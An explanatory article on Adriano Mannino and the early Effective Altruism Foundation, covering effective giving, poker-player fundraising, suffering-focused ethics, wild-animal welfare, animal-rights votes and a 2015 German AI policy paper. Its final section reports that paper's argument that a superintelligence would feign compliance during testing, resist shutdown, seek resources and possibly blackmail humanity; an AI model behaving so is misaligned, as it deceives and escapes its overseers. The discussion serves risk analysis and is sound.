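# Adriano Mannino and the Early Years of the Effective Altruism Foundation

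## Who Adriano Mannino is and which organisations he helped to found

Adriano Mannino is a Swiss philosopher and organiser who helped to start the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries. He studied philosophy and law in Bern and Zurich and later took a doctorate in Munich. According to the Parmenides Foundation's short biography, *Adriano Mannino*, he also co-founded and led three non-profit organisations, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety. He was president of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in Basel until he resigned. He and his colleagues there publicly argued for three positions, each of which met objections: that donors should rank charities by their effects, that reducing the suffering of all sentient beings (those that can suffer or feel well) comes first, and that advanced artificial intelligence is a global priority.

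Effective altruism is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, and the movement built on that idea. The movement arose in the English-speaking world at the end of the 2000s, but its best-known argument is older. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone would wade in, even if it ruined an expensive suit, and Singer concludes that we also owe help to distant strangers when the cost to us is similarly small. Effective altruists add that we should compare ways of helping. Singer later gave the example of a guide dog for a blind person in the United States, which costs about $40,000 to train. The same sum pays for operations that save the sight of some 800 people in Africa, at $50 a person.

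The movement's most publicised career advice is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Dinah Leuenberger (2018), in *Wieviel Gutes ist gut genug*, a Swiss magazine feature, profiled Jonas Müller, a software developer who had worked for a media-freedom non-profit in Sweden. After reading Singer, he accepted a lucrative offer in Switzerland because he thought the salary could do more good than his work had done. At 31 he was giving away 55 to 60 per cent of it. Georg von Schnurbein (2021), in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*, explains the premise behind such choices, which effective altruists call replaceability. If one person turns down a job at an investment bank, somebody else will take it and probably donate less. The donor should therefore compare taking the job with letting that other person have it,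 not with the job going unfilled. Von Schnurbein, who directs a centre for philanthropy studies at the University of Basel, is a critic of the movement and thinks that the end does not always justify the means.

### Two associations and a foundation

In Switzerland the movement grew out of organised humanism. GBS Schweiz, an association in Basel, was the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. It and another Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, paid for the same projects. Effective Altruism Switzerland had obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier, so some large early donations went there. It also employed some of the staff.

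Much of the early work was student organising. In 2014 the circle held 40 talks and meetups through university groups in Basel, Bern and St. Gallen, ran two three-day camps and published around 70 blog posts. In November 2015 GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and funds to the new Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved on 15 December. EAF's charter states its purpose as improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible using scientific methods. It also lists evidence-based poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and a responsible approach to future technologies.

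EAF worked as an incubator for projects that it had mostly inherited. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) collected money from poker players. Sentience Politics campaigned for animals. The Foundational Research Institute studied how to reduce suffering in the long run; its director was Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft employee whose research, according to the staff profile GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik*, concerned ways to steer new technologies, AI above all, onto ethically safer paths. The accounts of the three organisations together show where the money went:

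| Use of funds (Swiss francs) | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 728,067 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 |
| Outreach (in 2014, movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 |
| Research | 29,204 | 72,261 |
| Total | 795,369 | 1,119,338 |

More than 60 per cent of the money was passed on to other charities, and in 2014 donors could name the international charity they wanted to support. The board was free to decide how to use unrestricted donations, however, and in 2016 it put half of them, 438,622 of 877,918 francs, into the Foundational Research Institute, while REG received 69,073 francs.

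A November 2015 discussion paper on artificial intelligence from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) lists Mannino as co-president. When he left, EAF described him as a co-founder, its president and a board member, and as "the main creative mind behind many of our activities", but did not say when he took office. Farewell notices tend to be generous, so the phrase is weak evidence of who came up with those activities, though nobody else receives comparable credit in the notice.

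Lucius Caviola, one of Mannino's fellow founders, was giving talks on effective altruism at the University of St. Gallen in 2012. He describes himself as EAF's co-founder and former director, and he later became an adviser to the foundation. In a 2017 talk he warned that people who apply effective altruism unreflectively can neglect personal relationships, make bad life choices and, at worst, become fanatical. David Althaus, who wrote the AI paper with Mannino and four others, later headed EAF's board.

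### Raising for Effective Giving

REG grew out of Mannino's difficulty in persuading the public to give effectively. In *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, Jacob Goldstein (2014) reported for the American radio network NPR that when Mannino pitched the idea, many people thought it coldhearted to call some charities better than others. He needed people who had money and were used to thinking in rankings. Liv Boeree, a professional poker player, had been asking with some of her colleagues what they were contributing to the world. Mutual friends put her in touch with Mannino, and she went to Switzerland and had dinner with him. "They completely sold me," she told Goldstein.

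The project started in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung explains the reasoning behind it in *Effective Altruism*, a page on its joint project with GBS Schweiz. Good poker players maximise expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the play with the highest total. Donors can use the same method to choose between charities. About 50 professionals had joined when the foundation wrote the page, and PokerGO News later reported more than 300.

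Members promise to donate at least 2 per cent of their winnings. REG gave them a short list of charities, and a key criterion was how much money a charity needs to save one life. The list included groups that hand out deworming medicine and bed nets against malaria, and left out the biggest and most famous charities.

A pledge of two per cent would have come to $32,000 on Boeree's largest prize in Goldstein's account, $1.6 million, although she won it before REG existed. Igor Kurganov, another of the players, estimated in a 2014 post, *Helping people through poker*, that $500 a year protects 1,000 children against parasitic worms. At that rate, $32,000 would protect 64,000 children for a year. As of December 2014, Boeree had had no winnings to donate since the launch. Martin Jacobson, who wore a REG patch when he won that year's world championship, had promised hundreds of thousands of dollars.

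Kurganov was replying to Dan Colman, a player who had just won a very large tournament and then said publicly that poker harms the people who lose at it, often with money they cannot afford to lose. Kurganov agreed that poker harms the losers, but he again argued from replaceability that if Colman had not won, another player would have taken the same money and been less likely to give it away. He admitted that each additional professional does some harm by making the game a bit more attractive to newcomers, but thought that the number of people a donating player can help far outweighs this. His argument depends on how large that number is, and it doesn't justify a player who wins and keeps the money.

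Mannino is probably most safely described as a "co-initiator" of REG, because sources differ on who founded it. Goldstein reports that "the poker player and the philosopher" launched it with a few other people. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Raising for Effective Giving*, lists four founders, Boeree, Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber, and cites REG's own team page as it stood in 2022. Kurganov wrote that "we co-founded REG" but did not say who "we" were. According to the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, GBS Schweiz founded REG together with the players. The wiki entry is good evidence of whom REG presented as its founders. Goldstein's report is good evidence that Mannino helped to start REG, because it is closer to the events and draws on recorded interviews with both Mannino and Boeree within months of the launch. The two accounts can both be true if Mannino was acting for GBS Schweiz.

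Caviola puts the total that REG has raised from poker players at over $14 million. EAF tried to estimate, for one year, how much of the money it raised would have been given anyway. In *Review of Fundraising Activities of EAF in 2018*, Stefan Torges (2019) recorded $9,968,506 in donations through REG and a second service called regranting, and estimated that $5,545,762 of it, or 56 per cent, would not have been given otherwise. The two projects cost about $171,000 to run. After subtracting this and the $375,000 that staff could have donated had they been earning to give, Torges arrived at a net gain of about $5 million.

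More than half of the registered money came from a single campaign in December 2018, in which large donors matched other people's gifts. Torges counted the matching funds in full because the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG, but counted only a small share of the rest.

Regranting let people in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands deduct gifts to foreign charities from their taxes, and here Torges used a formula. Without the deduction, giving costs the donor more. Assume that each rise of one per cent in this cost lowers giving by about one per cent. For a donation *A* and a marginal tax rate *t*, the part that exists only because of the service is then

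*A* × (1 − √(1 − *t*)).

On this model, a German donor with a 33 per cent tax rate who gives €1,000 would have given about €819 without the deduction, so EAF credits itself with €181. Across all countries, this share was 15.5 per cent. Torges acknowledged not being confident in the method. But few fundraisers publish a figure that excludes nearly half of their own total, and doing so makes the claim that REG moved a lot of money fairly credible.

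### The dispute over ranking charities

REG's list put into practice the idea of ranking altruist efforts, which had already annoyed people. Mannino told Goldstein that some newspaper articles had criticised ranking and held that "we should sort of uniformly praise all altruist efforts", a view he disagreed with.

His side's case starts from how much charities differ in effectiveness. Evaluators such as GiveWell, an American organisation that compares charities on the evidence, have examined hundreds of them. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung concludes from this work that there is no evidence of any effect for many relief measures, while some organisations are several orders of magnitude more effective than others. Differences in income explain part of the gap. The philosopher William MacAskill, in an argument summarised by von Schnurbein, cites studies in which doubling a person's income raises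 well-being by the same amount at every income level. Doubling an income of $1,000 costs $1,000, and doubling one of $28,000 costs $28,000, so the same gain costs one twenty-eighth as much for the poorer person. If charities differ by anything like this much, a donor who refuses to compare them leaves people without help that the same money could have bought. Boeree said more bluntly that you can use mathematics to help people or stick your head in the sand.

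The newspapers had a point about donors, though. Von Schnurbein told Leuenberger that most people are satisfied by the "warm glow" of giving and care less about what happens to the money afterwards. Some of these donors may stop giving if they are told their gift was second-rate. That is a reason to be tactful, but one can praise everybody who gives and still publish a list of where the next franc does the most good. Von Schnurbein's observation also supports Mannino's diagnosis, because if donors mostly respond to a feeling, nothing steers their money to where it works.

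Von Schnurbein has more fundamental objections of his own, and he considers the movement dangerous as an answer to the world's problems. He objects to letting one number decide, though not to measurement itself, and he notes that the fashion for measuring charities is older than effective altruism. He argues that standardised programmes in stable countries score well while disaster relief and work in unstable regions cannot, so a ranking may send help to the people who are easiest to reach instead of those who are worst off. Work on human rights and stronger institutions drops off the list because it takes decades and is hard to measure. He also compares the expert who does the ranking to an "altruistic dictator" who decides for all donors which programmes deserve support.

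His best example is deworming, which REG's players were funding. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that treating children for worms improved their health and schooling at very low cost, and effective altruists strongly recommended such programmes from then on. Later studies confirmed these effects only in part or not at all. Von Schnurbein attributes this to the location of the original trial, a region where worms were unusually common and aggressive. If he is right, the 64,000 children whom a prize like Boeree's could treat is only a count of treatments, and the benefit of each treatment depends on where the child lives. This seriously weakens the case for deworming. It is less clear that it weakens the case for ranking itself, since it took further measurement to find the mistake, and a donor who gives up on rankings has no better way of learning where deworming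 works.

The most serious charge, according to von Schnurbein, is that effective altruism offers no systemic solutions. Soup kitchens eased poverty in nineteenth-century Europe, he writes, but economic growth ended it, and it is not enough to pull the child out of the pond if nobody teaches it to swim. In Leuenberger's feature, Müller answered that dewormed children go to school and educated societies are more stable, but this argument depends on the effect that the later studies put in doubt. A better answer is the popular initiative that EAF launched in the city of Zurich in 2016, which called for more development aid, to be spent by criteria of effectiveness, economy and transparency. Nearly 70 per cent of voters approved it in 2019, and the city's yearly contribution rose from between three and four million francs to more than eight million. Von Schnurbein himself reports this and grants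 that it shows how persuasive effective altruism can be.

Von Schnurbein's real disagreement with Mannino is over whether the good that different charities do can be measured on one scale. Ranking charities requires such a scale, whether in lives saved or in suffering prevented. Von Schnurbein thinks that dignity, freedom and fairness can't be converted into it, and he returns to Singer's guide dog example to argue this. He asks whether anyone would want to live in a society where an effective altruist can feel good about having helped many people while a blind neighbour can't take part in public life because nobody trains guide dogs any more. Mannino would have to reply that the 800 people who would otherwise go blind are someone's neighbours too.

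## The case for giving suffering priority, and the objections to it

Singer compared helping one group of humans with helping another, whereas EAF's charter covered all sentient beings. Mannino's circle held that preventing suffering comes first among the ways to help them. Philosophers call moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering "suffering-focused ethics."

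People often confuse suffering-focused ethics with negative utilitarianism, which is one strict member of a broader family of views. Utilitarians judge an act only by its effects on well-being. Strong negative utilitarians count only suffering, so for them the right act is the one that leaves the least of it. In a 2024 introduction, Knutsson and Vinding, who both defend suffering-focused views, described the rest of the family. Weak negative utilitarians also count happiness, but generally put suffering first. Others combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. In 1979, the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed that nobody may ever benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if that means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. According to the *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ*, the core claim of suffering-focused ethics is that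 reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, which can be true even if most lives contain more happiness than suffering.

### Four intuitions

The fullest statement of the view from Mannino's circle is *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly EAF's Foundational Research Institute. It is not quite clear who wrote the essay. A current catalogue lists only Lukas Gloor, with the date 2016, but Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) credits Gloor and Mannino, with the dates 2016 and 2018. Mannino therefore probably co-wrote an early version, though a bibliography entry is weak evidence and does not show which arguments were his. It is safer to read the essay as the institute's shared programme than as Mannino's personal theory.

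The essay rests on four intuitions, and a reader who accepts any one of them has some reason to put suffering first.

One argument for giving suffering priority is that making existing beings well off is more pressing than creating new happy ones. In one thought experiment, you can fly either to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or to a planet where 1,000 beings live in misery and give them the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000. The same people think it very bad to create new miserable beings, so their choice isn't just loyalty to whoever already exists. They would rather let 1,000 happy beings become miserable than create a million miserable ones.

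Another argument is that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture. But some people would rather endure a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a machine that simulates a perfect life, than die painlessly now. The Center replies that accepting a bargain for yourself differs from imposing it on others, and illustrates this with a day at the beach. Walking barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea hurts, but the swim is worth the pain. If you controlled a computer that could produce conscious experiences, you could use a tenth of its power for moments of burning feet and the rest for moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious that you should run this program, because the moments of burning feet contain nothing that makes up for the pain.

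The essay also draws on the Buddhist and Epicurean idea that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. In a thought experiment, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. You can't save them, but you can release a gas that would make them euphoric until then. Releasing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would be terrible.

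The remaining intuition is that good things have diminishing returns. Suppose we could multiply a population of ten billion perfectly happy people by a billion, but everyone's life would become much worse, with some strong suffering, though still worth living. Most people would keep the smaller population. Few of them think misery has diminishing returns too, because each additional life of agony seems as bad as the one before it.

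These arguments are not equally strong. The Center concedes that more people would see a loss if the monks started out euphoric and somebody took the euphoria away, but maintains that monks who are back in meditation are still perfectly fine. It also admits that diminishing returns are hard to build into a theory without seeming arbitrary, and that tiny pains in otherwise happy lives do not seem to add up to something terrible. The intuitions therefore support priority for severe suffering much better than priority for all suffering.

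### Can happiness outweigh severe suffering?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, made the opposing case in a 2013 essay, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He argues that strict versions of the view can favour outcomes that are worse for everybody. Suppose each person in a population would gladly accept a small pain for a great joy. Anyone who counts only the pain must prefer that they have neither. The beach example does not answer this objection, because it applies only where one person suffers and another benefits, and here the same people feel both the pain and the joy.

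A weaker view holds that enough happiness can outweigh small pains, but that no amount can outweigh pains above some threshold. Ord objects that, because pain comes in degrees, this view implies that there are two almost identical pains, one of which enough happiness could outweigh and the other of which no amount could. The Center acknowledges that such threshold views face philosophical difficulties and does not resolve them.

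Thomas Hurka, another philosopher, asks us to choose between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. A strong negative utilitarian must create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories have worse implications in choices of this kind, and that such choices may tell us little about real priorities, since nobody can choose which world to create. The second answer also weakens the case for putting suffering first, because that case depends on examples about empty planets and doomed monks, which are hard to trust if we dismiss the toothache example.

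The best-known objection is that such views favour a world without life. Painlessly killing every sentient being on Earth would end all suffering there, so strong negative utilitarians seem bound to approve of it. Knutsson and Vinding reply that this objection applies to only one of the views that give priority to suffering. People who also believe in rights, or who think that death is bad for whoever dies, can condemn the killing. They add that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that killing everyone, even painfully, would be right if a happier population resulted. This is a good reply to the objection about killing, but a right not to be killed doesn't change how a world with life compares with one without it. Anyone who thinks that no good can outweigh severe suffering will find it hard to avoid the conclusion that it would have been better if life had never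 arisen. Knutsson and Vinding accept this, and regard empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful". The Center wants activism to be non-violent and cooperative, so that people with different values can work together.

The central question is whether any amount of happiness can outweigh severe suffering. Knutsson and Vinding think of a victim who finds the agony unbearable, does not consent to it and judges that nothing could make up for it. They do not see how adding happy people elsewhere could make that acceptable. Their opponents can point to people who have suffered terribly and later say their lives were worth it. The Center's own discussion suggests that neither kind of testimony can settle the matter for everyone, because a person's judgement depends so much on when we ask. During the week of torture a person would give up anything to end it, but after some years of bliss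 the same person might be glad of the bargain. None of the objections above defeats the more modest claim that severe suffering matters far more than most people think, and that claim is enough to justify most of what Mannino's circle did.

### Mannino on wild animals

The best evidence of what Mannino himself argued is *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (2015), an article he signed alone as executive director of the Foundational Research Institute. It responds to *Zoopolis*, a 2011 book by the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka. They regard communities of wild animals as something like sovereign nations, which humans should normally leave alone, but they allow intervention in overwhelming catastrophes, such as a meteor impact or a devastating virus. Mannino accepts this rule and argues that many wild populations may be in a catastrophe all the time.

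His argument starts from how animals reproduce. We tend to picture animals that have few young and look after them, which biologists call K-selected. Far more common are r-selected species, which produce huge numbers of offspring and leave most of them to die. If a population stays the same size, then on average only two of a mother's offspring live to replace their parents. With *n* offspring, the share that dies first is 1 − 2/*n*. Applied to the lifetime numbers that Mannino quotes from the writer Fred Hapgood, the formula gives these results:

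| Animal | Offspring in a lifetime | Share that dies before replacing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Lioness | 20 | 90% |
| Pigeon | 150 | 98.7% |
| Mouse | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Trout | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Cod | 1,000,000 | 99.9998% |

Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that wild animals cope competently with challenges, and that predation is part of the context they live in, not a sign of failure. Mannino answers that if the defining features of a context cause catastrophe, "then so much the worse for the ...". He argues that we would call a human population a failed state if nearly all its members died painfully just after birth.

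This argument has a gap, because the arithmetic counts deaths while the catastrophe depends on how much the animals suffer. Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves mention that most eggs of many species never hatch, and a cod that dies as an egg has presumably felt nothing. Mannino does not discuss at what age a fish begins to feel. If fish begin to feel late, the share of lives that end painfully could be much smaller than the table suggests, though with numbers this large the total pain could still be great.

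Mannino raises the question of whether the happiness of many can outweigh the extreme suffering of some, but sets it aside as too controversial. His argument assumes only that a population in which almost everyone dies in pain shortly after birth is a catastrophe, which he thinks nobody disputes. A reader can accept this and still believe that happiness counts as much as suffering, so the article is not evidence that Mannino was a negative utilitarian.

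Even a real catastrophe creates no duty to act if acting makes things worse, so Mannino has to answer the ecological objection. Ecosystems are complicated and people have often damaged them, and Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that our fallibility is a reason not to intervene. Mannino replies that the damage came from people pursuing their own interests, and that interventions meant to help the animals have no bad record. This is true but not very reassuring, since hardly anyone has tried them on a large scale. He is more convincing when he points out that doing nothing also does harm, which people tend to overlook because they judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. He also thinks it is hard to make things much worse where nearly every animal dies horribly.

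That last point concerns only the animals' own welfare. Mannino grants that humanity has shrunk nature in ways that endanger global stability, which he calls an enormously bad consequence that any responsible intervention must avoid. His recommendations for now are therefore modest: a large research programme in "welfare biology", the study of how well or badly wild animals live, and then a long phase of small trials. People might try something bigger, such as fertility control across species or a gradual shift from r-selected to K-selected animals, only if these trials went well. This answers much of the ecological objection, because an ecologist who distrusts large interventions can still support the research.

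Kymlicka raised a different worry when Mannino interviewed him in 2014. He accepted that a hiker might make a noise to save an animal from a predator, and that people might protect wild populations from a new parasite. But he feared that systematic help would turn the wild into a "natural zoo" and take away the animals' autonomy. Mannino thinks systematic help differs from these cases only in degree. If we ought to protect one animal from a predator, we presumably ought to protect the next one too. As for autonomy, he doubts that billions of animals that are starving or being eaten alive would choose the status quo if they could understand the alternatives.

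Another question is whether we owe animals help or only owe it to them not to harm them. Mannino argues that if we refrain from harming animals because harm is bad for them, we have the same reason to help them, because they are also worse off when we don't. He adapts Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, replacing the child with a piglet. He also argues that helping is the cautious choice, because it isn't wrong to help when we have no duty to, but it could be seriously wrong not to help when we do. This argument assumes that the help works and violates nobody's rights, and Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that we can count on either.

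Mannino developed this line of thought alongside others. In January 2014, GBS Schweiz's *Crucial Questions in the Debate about Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, an unsigned blog post written as "we", had already asked how bad wild animals' lives are, whether we could improve them, and how far we must help, the same three questions Mannino asks. The post was bolder in places, saying that if wild populations contain more bad than good, it would be good to change them radically "or even to prevent their existence". In the article, Mannino says more cautiously that a smaller future population can be better than a catastrophic one. *The Case for Intervention in Nature on Behalf of Animals* (Torres, 2015), published in the same issue of the journal as Mannino's article, reviewed the main arguments against intervention.

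### Sentience Politics and the 2022 votes

Mannino's political work concerned animals that humans use. The University of Fribourg's *Sentience Politics* (2015) announced a public talk for 7 May that year by Mannino, co-initiator of the organisation Sentience Politics. He would explain why he campaigned for all sentient beings and argue that promoting a plant-based diet helps humans, other animals and the environment. In 2016, as the organisation's president, he and several colleagues wrote two papers with concrete demands.

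*Grundrechte für Primaten* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016), with Mannino as third author, called for basic rights for primates in the constitution of a Swiss canton. An English version, *Fundamental Rights for Primates* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016), followed in May. The paper argues that non-human primates are highly complex beings with an essential interest in living with body and mind intact, and that existing law hardly accommodates this interest. It therefore demands fundamental rights to life and to physical and mental integrity. This argument about interests and rights doesn't follow directly from putting suffering first, since a painless killing would violate a right to life without causing the animal any suffering.

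The reason for beginning with primates, when there are so many more chickens and fish, was partly strategic. A fundraising post by Jonas_ (2016), *Political initiative*, explained that Sentience Politics would collect 3,000 signatures in Basel to force what it expected to be the world's first binding vote on fundamental rights for a non-human species. A win could set a legal precedent for other species and make more far-reaching demands possible. The campaign needed €80,000. *Political initiative* described even a defeat with more than 35 per cent in favour as an "awareness victory".

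Renninger and Buch (2018), writing at the University of Zurich, criticised the initiative. They argue that Swiss law already requires a weighing of interests that keeps animals' suffering and violations of their dignity to a minimum. Sentience Politics' *Political level* says instead that, despite ethics committees, the consideration of primates' interests often becomes a mere formality. Renninger and Buch also accuse the campaign of not disclosing its intentions. They are only half right, because the fundraising post had openly stated the wider aims two years earlier, though in English and to effective altruists rather than to the voters of Basel.

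The other paper concerns far more animals. *Cultured Meat* (Rorheim, Mannino and colleagues, 2016) argues for growing meat from animal cells instead of raising and slaughtering animals. Industrial farms rear more than 60 billion sentient animals a year, which the abstract describes as an ongoing moral catastrophe. It also links the industry to pandemics, climate change and wasted resources. Rorheim and colleagues see lack of funding as the main obstacle, because cultured meat needs large investments before it can compete on price. They want money to go first to technology for mass production, then to a fact-based public discussion, and finally to marketing. The proposal fits suffering-focused ethics better than the primate initiative does, because it could spare huge numbers of animals without people first having to accept that animals have rights.

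Basel-Stadt voted on the primate initiative on 13 February 2022, after a debate that included researchers such as Valerio Mante of the University of Zurich. About 75 per cent of voters rejected it, and the 25 per cent in favour was well below the share the campaign had set as an awareness victory. In a national vote on 25 September, about 63 per cent of voters rejected an initiative launched by Sentience Politics to abolish factory farming.

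The results are good evidence that neither proposal was close to a majority, but little evidence about whether animals' suffering deserves priority. A voter could agree that it does and still reject the primate clause, for example because she thought, like Renninger and Buch, that existing law already limits the suffering. Another might vote yes only because he disliked experiments on monkeys. The two percentages are hard to compare because different electorates answered different questions. Zurich's 2019 vote for more development aid calls for the same caution, because those voters were deciding how to help other humans and did not have to change what they ate.

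## The 2015 discussion paper on artificial intelligence

EAF's charter also called for a responsible approach to future technologies. On 12 November 2015, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) applied this aim to artificial intelligence (AI) in a 17-page discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz*. They wanted the world to treat AI as a global priority, like climate change or the prevention of war.

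Four of the six authors worked for EAF: Mannino, David Althaus, Jonathan Erhardt and Lukas Gloor. Adrian Hutter was a physicist at the University of Basel, and Thomas Metzinger was a professor of philosophy in Mainz who works on consciousness and the self. Eight professors backed only the paper's "core points", so it is unclear how many of them accepted the chapters on superintelligence and conscious machines. Fred Hamker, Malte Helmert, Marius Kloft and Franz Josef Radermacher held chairs in AI, machine learning or databases, and Manfred Hild and Stefan Kopp worked on digital and social cognitive systems. The other two were Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, and Eric Hilgendorf, who headed a research centre on robot law.

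The subject was in the news. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had held a conference on it in Puerto Rico in January. In December, the Washington Post argued that the movement for beneficial AI had just gone mainstream, according to the institute's review of the year (Conn, 2015).

### Present systems and automation

Mannino and colleagues begin with the algorithms of their own day. In the American stock market crash of 2010, trading programs interacted in unforeseen ways, and important shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes before recovering. They warn that a similar failure in military systems might be irreversible. A program that rates borrowers can also discriminate against a group without being designed to. They therefore adopt four principles from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick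 Bostrom. Experts should be able to understand how an AI works and to predict what it will do, both in time to veto it. The AI should be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Mannino and his co-authors are otherwise enthusiastic about these systems. Road accidents killed 1.24 million people in 2010, almost always because of human error. They argue that driverless cars were already safer than human drivers, but their evidence is thin, consisting of a magazine article and a report by the broadcaster CNBC.

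The paper cites a 2013 analysis by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which found that 47 per cent of jobs in the United States would very probably be automatable in 10 to 20 years. Jobs that need social intelligence, creativity or dexterity, such as public relations, fashion design and surgery, would be the hardest to automate. Automation raises average living standards, but the typical person can still gain nothing. Without regulation, wages for work that machines can also do might fall below what people need to live on.

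### The argument about superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses humans in every respect, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skill. Mannino and colleagues think machines will probably reach this level one day, because computers have large advantages over brains. Their components work millions of times faster than neurons, a supercomputer can be as big as a factory hall, and software is easy to edit and copy. Engineers trying to build intelligence should also need much less time than evolution, which produced human intelligence without aiming at it.

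Their case that such a machine would be dangerous starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. An AI pursues whatever goals its makers have given it, on purpose or by accident, and it would be a mistake to expect it to care about ethics just because humans do. Some critics say that giving a machine human values amounts to enslaving it. Mannino and his co-authors reply that a machine has no "true" goals before somebody builds it, and that parents don't enslave their children by teaching them values.

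This shows that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but not that it is likely. They point out that ethical goals are a tiny part of all possible goals, but engineers do not pick goals at random. They take a better reason to worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Engineers would have to work out which goals are right and then express them in code without unintended results, and both tasks are very hard.

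*Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks* argues that machines with quite different final goals would share intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them if it keeps running, keeps its goal, becomes more intelligent and gets more computers. If a machine's goal gives no weight to the welfare of sentient beings, it would cause death and suffering wherever that was useful, even without malice.

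Many people would answer that we could simply pull the plug on a dangerous superintelligence. The discussion paper replies that a superintelligence would foresee this and behave as its makers wish until it had found a way to prevent it. If that is right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous machine waiting for its chance would behave like a harmless one. The paper adds that the machine might use unknown security holes to break into banks and nuclear arsenals and blackmail humanity. This scenario is much more speculative, and the argument does not depend on it.

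Much of this comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the German paper also cites for the advantages of hardware and for a survey of experts. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommended the book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI, without endorsing everything in it. The German paper therefore added little new evidence about superintelligence, but it brought the argument to German-speaking readers and attached political demands to it.

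None of these steps yields a probability. The conclusion therefore depends on a rule for decisions under uncertainty, that costly precautions are worthwhile even against a small risk if enough is at stake. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is 1 in 1,000, and that a research programme costing a billion francs would lower it by a tenth, to 9 in 10,000. The expected number of lives saved is

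8,000,000,000 × (0.0010 − 0.0009) = 800,000,

or one life for every 1,250 francs. Rich countries routinely pay far more than that to save a life through medicine or road safety. However, the result depends on the assumption that a billion francs would lower the risk by a tenth, and in 2015 nobody could show that it would. Mannino and colleagues add that if the first attempt to give a superintelligence ethical goals fails, there may be no second.

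### Machines that might suffer

The last chapter of the paper is about machines as possible victims. It uses four conditions from Metzinger that any being must meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a phenomenal self-model, which means that it experiences itself as a self.
3. It can represent negative states, in which its own preferences are frustrated, as part of this self-model.
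4. The self-model is "transparent". In Metzinger's usage this means that the system cannot recognise it as a model, so that what it perceives feels irrevocably real and it has to identify with the pain.

These conditions are demanding. A program that prints the words "I am in pain" does not meet any of them just by printing them.

Mannino and his colleagues report fairly solid agreement among experts that machines can be conscious in principle, at least if they are neuromorphic, meaning that their hardware has the same functional organisation as a brain. Experts disagreed about whether a brain simulated on an ordinary computer, such as the one the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne was trying to build, could be conscious. Mannino and his colleagues conclude that many sufficiently complex computers, including ordinary ones, might conceivably be able to suffer.

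If a simulated brain were conscious, researchers might put it and many copies of it into depressive states to study depression. Metzinger feared that such beings would be second-class citizens, without rights and used as replaceable tools, and that they might experience themselves that way. Because software is easy to copy, the worst case is an astronomical number of victims. People in effective altruism now call this an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. A small mistake would be enough to cause it, even without a hostile machine or cruel people, for example if we wrongly classified a type of computer as unconscious and then built billions of them.

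The paper comes closest to the suffering-focused ethics of Mannino's circle in this worst case, which someone worried only about human extinction would have no particular reason to include. It is also the most speculative part of the paper, since the machines would have to be conscious, able to suffer and vast in number, all without people noticing or caring.

### What the authors asked for

The paper makes six proposals, which it calls measures, for three periods:

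| Period | Measure |
|---|---|
| Now | Promote a factual public debate about AI |
| Now | Adapt the law and oblige manufacturers to invest more in safety and reliability |
| Medium term | Examine whether welfare systems can cope with automation, and consider a basic income or a negative income tax |
| Long term | Fund research on the risks of AI and on how to prevent them |
| Long term | Promote international research collaboration |
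| Long term | Put research on brain-like AI that is likely to be able to suffer under ethics committees |

Nine more detailed recommendations accompany the measures. Some are quite ordinary, such as better education and more information for decision-makers. One of these lists four organisations that support the cause, including EAF.

The paper proposed that anyone applying for AI research funding should have to state which parts of the project affect safety and take suitable precautions. Mannino and his colleagues justified this by the neglect of AI safety. They knew of only one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that gave top priority to the field's theoretical and technical problems.

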